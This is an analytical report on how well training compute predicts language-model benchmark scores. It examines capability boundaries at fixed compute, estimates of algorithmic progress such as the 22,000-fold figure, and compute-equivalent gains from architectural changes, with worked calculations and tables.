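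Some of this variation reflects the different purposes models are trained for. Meta made CodeLlama 7B by training Llama 2 7B further on code, which took about a quarter more compute. In Ruan and colleagues' table, CodeLlama scores 34 per cent on the programming benchmark HumanEval, up from Llama 2's 13, but 31 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, down from 44. CodeLlama would therefore look inefficient in a regression of MMLU scores on compute.

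### Why the share depends on the sample

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This does not contradict the 32 per cent figure, which is compute's share of the variation among 809 models. For the frontier figure, they split the log-odds of a period's top-scoring model into the regression's components and calculated compute's share of the total. That share was 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last.

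The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is easier to interpret than a share of either score. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, a factor of about 5,000. That is 3.7 tenfold steps, each worth 0.789 in log-odds, so compute adds 2.9 and, on these numbers, more than accounts for the improvement by itself. Shared progress adds another 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI adds 0.3. Because the total exceeds the actual rise, the residual has to contribute −1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

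A 5,000-fold difference in compute swamps most differences in recipe, but compute explains nothing about the gap between two models that had equal amounts of it. The share of variation that compute explains therefore depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. Suppose that the slope is 0.79 and that everything other than compute scatters scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 log-odds. If s is the standard deviation of log₁₀(compute), then

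share explained = (0.79 s)² / ((0.79 s)² + 0.8²)

In a sample where compute typically varies by a factor of two either way (s = 0.3), compute explains 8 per cent of the variation in scores. It explains 49 per cent when the typical factor is ten (s = 1) and 80 per cent when the factor is 100 (s = 2), although compute has the same effect on scores in all three samples.

In Mertens and colleagues' sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. Compute would probably explain much less of the difference between models within a factor of ten of each other in compute, which are the ones people usually want to compare, than it does in the full sample.

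Recipes also matter more for reaching a modest score with little compute. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and the developer and period terms contributed about equally to the drop. Including small developers raises the reduction to about 8,000-fold.

How much compute explains also depends on the difficulty of the benchmark. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) compared Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on two hard tests. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP do no better than guessing, and some do worse because they misunderstand the question format, so compute predicts almost nothing in that range. Above it, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with a score about 12 percentage points higher. On MATH Level 5,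 the gain is about 17 points, but scores vary much more among models with similar compute.

At 12 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute adds less than 4 points, and a better training recipe can easily outweigh that. On both tests, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute. The trends leave out many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

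### Does the frontier result hold up?

The calculation for GPT-4.5 assumes that a tenfold increase in compute improves large models as much as small ones. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 log-odds per tenfold increase for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. At 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase adds 1.7 log-odds instead of 2.9. The split changes the conversion of progress into compute even more. Progress between the first and last periods is equivalent to 1.7 times the compute among the smaller models and about 51 times among the larger ones.

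Each half has only 61 models, so neither slope is precise. Returns to compute may diminish at the top, but errors in the compute figures could produce the same pattern. If the data overstate the compute of the largest models, those models are plotted too far to the right, which makes the fitted line too flat.

The data almost certainly overstate GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from Alan D. Thompson's website, LifeArchitect.ai, which put the compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some of the site's estimates are also partly circular. For example, Thompson estimated Grok-3's size partly from its benchmark performance.

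Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, about 60 times lower than the figure in the regression. Epoch AI also inferred its number from benchmark scores, so it can't show which figure is right. An estimate from the hardware is more independent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilization the total is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the upper end is a seventh of the figure in the regression. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

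Redoing the calculation with the hardware range, and leaving the other estimates alone, gives the following contributions to the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5:

| Contribution | Mertens and colleagues (4 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | Low hardware estimate (1.2 × 10²⁶) | High hardware estimate (5.7 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
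| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model residual | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute is still the largest contribution, but its share falls from more than the whole rise to between two-thirds and nine-tenths of it. GPT-4.5 also looks less inefficient. A proper refit would also change the slope and the OpenAI term, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

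The starting point is also questionable, because OpenAI released the original GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period, and it was much stronger than Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the hardware range for GPT-4.5, frontier compute grew by a factor of 6 to 27 from GPT-4 over those two years, rather than 5,000.

Because the compute estimates for closed models are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models. DeepSeek V3 is the top remaining model, at 73.2 per cent, and compute still makes the largest contribution to its improvement over Llama 2 70B, at +1.5 log-odds. But they put DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using all its 671 billion parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only the active parameters, the 6ND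 formula (six times parameters times training tokens) gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 14.8 trillion training tokens, only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

At the same slope, quadrupling compute would raise the score by about 0.5 log-odds, but it rose by 1.8, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than compute. The same overcount may partly explain why DeepSeek appears so much less efficient than Microsoft. Compute probably drove much of the progress at the frontier, but the 80 to 90 per cent figure is not very reliable because it is based on too few models and their compute figures are too uncertain.

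Other features of the data make compute look less predictive than it is. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where 770 of the entries derive from 211 base models. Many are fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone trained a little further. Mertens and colleagues generally give a fine-tune the training compute of its base model. Two fine-tunes of the same model then have equal compute but often different scores, which compute can't explain. The 45 per cent figure for major developers is probably a better guide to models that companies trained from scratch.

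The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. Adding them did not change the shares of variation, but progress at the frontier then appeared to depend less on compute. That trend continued after the sample ended in March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

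Compute tracks benchmark scores much more closely among models with efficient training recipes. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it uses curves fitted only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It tested the method on held-out models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error in its published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁴. The test covered only a handful of models, but the contrast with the 41-fold gap within companies suggests that much of the scatter comes from models that perform well below the best for their compute and so don't affect a capability boundary.

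## Does a compute budget set a stable ceiling on scores?

At 10²⁴ FLOP, a trend line through all models estimates the score a typical developer gets, but a compute cutoff depends on how good the best models below it can be. If weak developers copy the best ones' methods, the average score rises but the upper limit doesn't. A better method found by one developer may raise the limit while barely changing the average.

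Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit, the capability boundary, from about 5,000 existing results, mainly from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They then evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models are fine-tunes, and each counts as having its base model's pre-training compute. The boundary therefore describes what developers can achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute and their best post-training.

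### Fitting the upper edge

The simplest estimate of the boundary would be the best score at each level of compute. But the best of 500 models will usually beat the best of 20 even if both groups use the same methods, and a single cheat can set the record. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, which its maker named "Benchmaxx", scores 83 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and 48 per cent on MATH Level 5. The next-best fine-tunes of the same model score 36 and 8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 per cent of models at a given compute exceed, and fit an S-shaped curve to it:

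score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, and y₀ + L is the level at which it flattens out. The constants a and b set its position and steepness, and b can't be negative, so the curve never falls as compute rises. The fit penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which leaves about 2 per cent of models above. At 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3 8B used, the estimated boundaries are:

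| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Base models already come close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but they fall far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so post-training makes much more difference on those two benchmarks.

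### How stable is the boundary?

To test whether the boundary moves, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters, ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and counted how many of the next period's models scored below it. If the boundary is stable, 98 per cent should. On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more new models than expected scored above the boundary, mainly when the boundary from the first period was tested on the second.

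An error of 2 points is weak evidence that the boundary is accurate. The boundary is meant to have 98 per cent of models below it, so even one that was far too high would be off by only 2 points. If the boundary is too low, an error of 2 points means that 4 per cent of new models beat it, twice as many as expected. The penalty used for fitting is a better check because it grows when the curve is too high, and it also stayed steady on the same four tasks. Averaged over all six tasks, the penalty on new models was 21 per cent lower for the S-curve than for a flat line that ignored compute. So compute helps to locate the boundary, but a flat line does better than one might expect.

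Three months is also a short time for training methods to change, and many of the models shared the same pre-training. The first period includes 167 fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B and the last includes 197. Comparing these fine-tunes can show whether post-training improved over the year, but not whether developers had learned to pre-train more efficiently.

The 2,400 extra models extend the test to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The old boundary still held as an upper limit on every task except MATH Level 5. This is the best evidence that the boundary is stable, but it has the same weakness. Of the 1,346 new entries whose base models Zhang and colleagues list, at least 1,051 use one from 2024 or earlier. The scoring method may also affect whether the boundary moves. On the four stable tasks, the leaderboard compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, so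 the model can't work through the problem in writing first. The model writes out an answer only on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two tasks where the boundary moved.

Each three-month test covers only the range of compute that both periods share. The largest base models with at least ten entries, such as Llama 3.1 70B, used roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the tests can't show where the boundary lies at 10²⁶ FLOP. When Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to a smaller set of frontier models, including closed ones, scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, did not rise.

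Zhang and colleagues also say that a new architecture or training recipe could raise the boundary at fixed compute. Too many new models would then score above the old boundary, and someone would have to refit it. The method can detect this change once enough such models appear, but past stability doesn't rule out a future change.

### How fast does the compute for a given ability fall?

One can also hold capability fixed and track the compute needed to reach it. In their Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues used the slopes of the Llama families to estimate that this compute falls about sixfold a year. They also tried a more direct method that doesn't need those slopes. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide, or a bit under a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In each band, they identified the first model and then each later one that used less compute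 than every earlier model in the band.

In the ten bands with enough data, compute requirements fell by a median of about 10-fold a year, but the estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute requirements would fall 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

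They also measured how much capability rose with compute held fixed, within a factor of √2 either way. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. Based on the return to compute they estimated from the Llama models, a gain of 0.4 units would otherwise take about 11 times the compute, which is close to the 10-fold figure. This is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates come from the same models.

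*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) applied much the same method to models from March 2023 to September 2025, using a capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by a weighted average of 57-fold. The estimate for one level was about 30,000-fold. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 still gives about 3,000-fold, so that model alone doesn't explain the extreme result. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

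A comparison of two Qwen models is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, was trained with about a tenth of the compute, and scored higher. But it got those scores by reasoning at length before answering. Scher points out that it costs about as much per token as Qwen2.5-72B and uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to run.

Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly anyone can match an existing ability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the ability is possible and can train on the outputs of the first model to have it. Catch-up is also the more relevant rate for a boundary at fixed compute, because that boundary moves regardless of where the improvement comes from.

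Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, lead author of the Rosetta Stone study, reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Ho admits that the evidence is poor. Many studies assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and dropping that assumption could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which had about the same training compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, and the gap implies a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

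Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI figure of a halving every 8 months, or 2.8-fold a year, a guess of 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 3-fold estimate based on the falling price of running models. The Epoch AI figure comes from work on pre-training only, while Scher's includes gains from post-training, so the two measure different things.

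*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of how fast the compute needed for an ability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A tenfold drop takes about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

### Can both findings be right?

The boundary can barely move even while the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, partly because a large saving in compute corresponds to only a modest gain in score. In Denain's data, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. If the same slope applies at the boundary, a tenfold yearly fall in required compute would raise it by about 12 points a year, or 3 points in a three-month test. A threefold yearly fall would raise it by about 1.4 points a quarter. A count of how many new models cross the old curve could easily miss a shift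 that small, especially when most of the new models are fine-tunes of old ones.

This doesn't explain why the boundary held for another year on tasks other than mathematics. The old base models and the multiple-choice scoring are probably part of the reason, but progress may also really be slower on some abilities than others. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, so their figure averages abilities that may improve at very different rates.

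The direct estimates of falling compute also follow record-setting models, which are the most likely to have an underestimated compute figure or an unusually lucky result. Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile to avoid being misled by such models, but that choice may also make their curve slow to reflect a new method that only a few developers know. A regulator worried about the first dangerous model below a cutoff might care more about that model than about the percentile.

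Over a longer period, even the boundary for academic knowledge rises. In a separate analysis of the leaderboard and their newer evaluations combined, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary by model size instead of compute. Between the start and end of the data, the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5.

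Some of these gains came from more compute, because developers now train models of a given size on more text. Llama 2 13B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-14B on 18 trillion, so the MMLU-Pro figures can't show how much the boundary would have moved at fixed compute. In mathematics, better training must account for most of the rise, probably including the reinforcement learning that developers now use for the subject. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leaderboard boundary at that level was 54 per cent. In Denain's MATH data, scores rise 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching 94 per cent through compute alone would require more than 200 times as much.

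The boundary on MATH Level 5 also rose mainly among high-compute models, with little sign of improvement among models with less compute. This may be because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, as Ho suggests when discussing a controlled study that tried to explain an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. If so, a boundary that looks stable among small models could still be moving among large ones.

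### Training on the test task

Better preparation for the tests may account for some of the apparent fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. Developers increasingly choose training data with benchmarks in mind, for example by including practice questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). They don't consider it cheating, because developers aren't training on the test questions themselves.

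On MMLU, newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same pre-training compute, which makes them look more efficient. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, so that all were equally prepared. The newer models' advantage then disappeared, and old and new models followed the same scaling law. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller scale than it had without fine-tuning, so part of the apparent emergence was due to the smaller models' lack of practice with the task.

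The result fits the stable boundaries on knowledge tests and suggests that some estimates of how much compute requirements have fallen are too high. It can't be extended to every ability, because practicing MMLU questions is very different from, for example, learning to carry out a long programming task. Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing benchmarks for which major developers publish scores with those for which they don't. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison would not detect practice that raises scores on both groups equally.

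Scores after this kind of tuning are more useful for judging a compute cutoff, because someone who wants a model for one dangerous task can fine-tune it, usually with very little compute compared with the original training.

### Do small models now beat large ones?

Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Dubach relays two of her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hooker also plots two years of submissions to Hugging Face's leaderboard and finds the same pattern across many models.

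These examples compare models by parameter count, but the gap in compute can be much smaller. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about five times the training compute, because Meta trained Llama on far more text. Falcon and BLOOM were also inefficient for their compute. A small new model that beats them shows how far a large model can fall below the boundary, but the boundary could still rise steadily with compute. Only small models that match the best large ones would be evidence against it.

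Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's leaderboard analysis and found that the answer depends on the task. They counted how often a model with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model released by then. On the older version of the leaderboard, the scores of large and small models converged on many tests. Most of those tests had become too easy or may have leaked into training data. On the newer version, small models overtook large ones much more often on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. The count favours small models somewhat because it compares each large model with the best of many small ones.

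The estimates by model size avoid that problem because they use the 98th percentile. In log-odds, extra parameters still raise the boundary on both tests, and by more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. But 13-billion-parameter models already reach 94 per cent on MATH Level 5, so a larger model can gain at most 6 percentage points there. On MMLU-Pro, where the smaller models reach only 52 per cent, larger models still score clearly higher.

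## How is a better method converted into equivalent compute?

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, whether threefold or sixtyfold a year, all express better methods as a multiple of compute, called the compute-equivalent gain. Most of them treat this gain as the same for small and large training runs. If it depends on the size of the run, a gain measured at one compute budget can be badly wrong at another, and so can any effective compute figure based on it.

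### From a lower loss to a compute factor

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a better method as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance the old method reaches with C.

Suppose that both methods follow power laws above the same floor, E:

old: L = E + a × C^(−α)

new: L = E + b × C^(−β)

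To find f, set the new method's loss at C/f equal to the old method's loss at C. The floor cancels, which leaves

b × (C/f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant, (a/b)^(1/β). If the new method's curve is steeper (β greater than α), the gain grows with compute. If it is flatter, the gain shrinks and eventually drops below 1, so a method that helps small models can harm large ones.

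As an example, take two methods that both have Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 and no floor, and suppose the new method's loss is 5 per cent lower. Then f = (1/0.95)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.95)^20 ≈ 2.8, so a 5 per cent lower loss is worth 2.8 times the compute. (If the old loss is 5 per cent above the new one, which is a slightly smaller gap, the factor is 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65.)

The equivalent compute is very sensitive to the scaling law's exponent and its floor, the loss that more compute cannot remove. With the Chinchilla law's exponent of about 0.15, cutting the loss above the floor by 5 per cent is equivalent to using only 1.4 times the compute. But Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 was only about 0.25 above the floor, so cutting its total loss by 5 per cent would remove two-fifths of that gap, equivalent to using roughly 26 times the compute. If the new method can get below the old method's floor,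 no amount of compute lets the old method catch up, and the equivalent compute is undefined.

*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) works through a case in which two architectures have the same scaling exponents. The compute factor between them is the same at every loss, but the gap between their losses shrinks towards zero as compute grows. A tiny improvement in a large model's loss can therefore represent the same compute gain as a much bigger improvement in a small model's.

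Researchers disagree about whether exponents differ much between methods. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic properties of today's language models determine the exponents, and that data and design details change only the coefficients, a and b. On this view, most gains are constant. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to transformers that improved the exponent, so their advantage grew with scale, but it also describes constant improvements as more common.

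### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of the total gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) and assumes constant exponents. Ho and colleagues collected the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and training token counts for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

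From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to about 22,000-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure to 2012–2023.) The 2024 paper calls this a naive extrapolation and gives good reasons to doubt it. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and some recent methods might do little for models as small as those of 2014. The researchers also found that versions of the formula that let the exponents vary fitted the data about as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell whether gains depend on scale.

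Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that the fit may underestimate the return to extra data if developers' choices of dataset size were related to how good their methods were. The fit put that return at only about 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed find a much higher return. Because the fit divides the yearly improvement by this return to get its rate of progress, too low a return makes the rate too high. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the rate may be overstated by a factor of about nine. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would reduce 22,000-fold to about threefold. That is less than most estimates for the transformer alone, so the correction probably goes too far, but the estimate is still very sensitive to the exponent for data, which is badly measured.

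### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or reverts one component of a model and measures how much worse it gets. They modified a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the changes gave small gains. A newer activation function, the formula applied inside each layer, gave a gain of 1.17, and a better way of marking word order gave 1.44. Schedules for lowering the learning rate differed by less than 5 per cent. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after. The AdamW optimizer, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, gave 1.67 over the simpler method it replaced.

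The gains from separate improvements also did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one token at a time, carries forward a fixed-size memory, and was the leading design for text before the transformer. Multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

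Those last two numbers include the switch from LSTM to transformer. Dividing it out leaves a factor of about 6 in both cases, so the whole shortfall comes from the four smaller changes. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others of their own era, so reverting one at a time hurts performance more than it otherwise would. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

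The total gain at this small scale stays below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold, even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models.

The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted power laws to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

| Design | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
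| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the gain from the newer components is nearly constant. The LSTM's curve is flatter. It needs 7.9 times the compute of the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times to reach 2.5 above the floor. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

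These figures use the transformer's compute as the reference point, while the f(C) above uses the old method's. Rewriting the same equation in terms of the new method's compute, C′, gives a gain proportional to C′^(β/α − 1). With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, but by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's. A report of a gain that varies with scale therefore needs to state which method's compute is the reference point, as well as the baseline.

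The other large gain that depends on scale came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size with the Chinchilla split. Gundlach and colleagues assume the Chinchilla law is correct and calculate how much compute the older advice wastes. By their formula, the two approaches are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla split has a 3.7-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's budget in 2023, and an advantage of about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are theoretical, and it is unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

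At the 2023 budget, the gains combine as follows:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the older advice | 352 |
| Moving to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total (before rounding) | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 might come from better data, better tokenizers, many small methods that the study left out, or errors in either estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes might be equivalent to only about a 20-fold increase in compute.

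### How far the curves can be trusted

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Based on the fitted curve, an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to get within 2.5 of the floor, so even the 29-fold gain seems to rely on extrapolating the LSTM's curve to about eight times the compute of that run.

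The total gain relies heavily on extrapolation. A 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need over 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Part of the gain comes from a published estimate for mixture-of-experts, but the LSTM curve still has to hold for more than eight orders of magnitude of compute beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic even though it counts only the five orders of magnitude on the transformer's side.

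To test how sensitive the total is to the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents, Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25 per cent larger and smaller, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total ranged from 485, about 45 times below the 22,000-fold estimate, to 35,860. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it only reflects how well a straight line fits the points and does not include the possibility that someone could train a better LSTM.

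That is a real possibility because, although the researchers tuned the learning rate for each design, few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. Lourie and colleagues' tuning experiments showed that poor settings easily distort a curve fitted to small models. All the models also processed only 128 tokens at a time, which could understate the transformer's advantage because longer texts would probably favour it. The comparison also used a plain LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned version is competitive with transformers, so the gain applies to a particular pair of designs and is weak evidence about recurrent models in general.

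Other estimates of the transformer's gain vary widely. Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit gives a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula assumes that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the fit could not show a gain that grows much with scale. They also cite Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 61, which comes from a translation task.

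*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the translation results in the original transformer paper. The base transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger transformer roughly matched a system that had used 52 times its compute. The paper estimates the gain at 20 to 50 times. These results come from models actually trained at about the scale of 2017, so they support a large gain at that scale without extrapolation, but they can't show whether the gain kept growing afterwards.

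### Do small improvements keep their value?

Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. To test this division, they trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each gain by counting how many steps a variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached that loss, they counted how many steps the baseline needed to match the variant's best loss.

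| Method | Classified as | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper treats this as support for its two categories, since the first group helped at both sizes and the second went from harmful to roughly neutral. But the first group's gains shrank a lot, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, these methods would be worth very little in a large model. The second group's figures also conflict with the paper's definition of gain. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so their gains there should be at least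 1.

The combined gains are also close to what multiplication predicts, 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one. That conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains combine badly. With two model sizes and a handful of methods, the experiment is too small to settle whether small improvements multiply. The answer probably depends on which ones a researcher combines.

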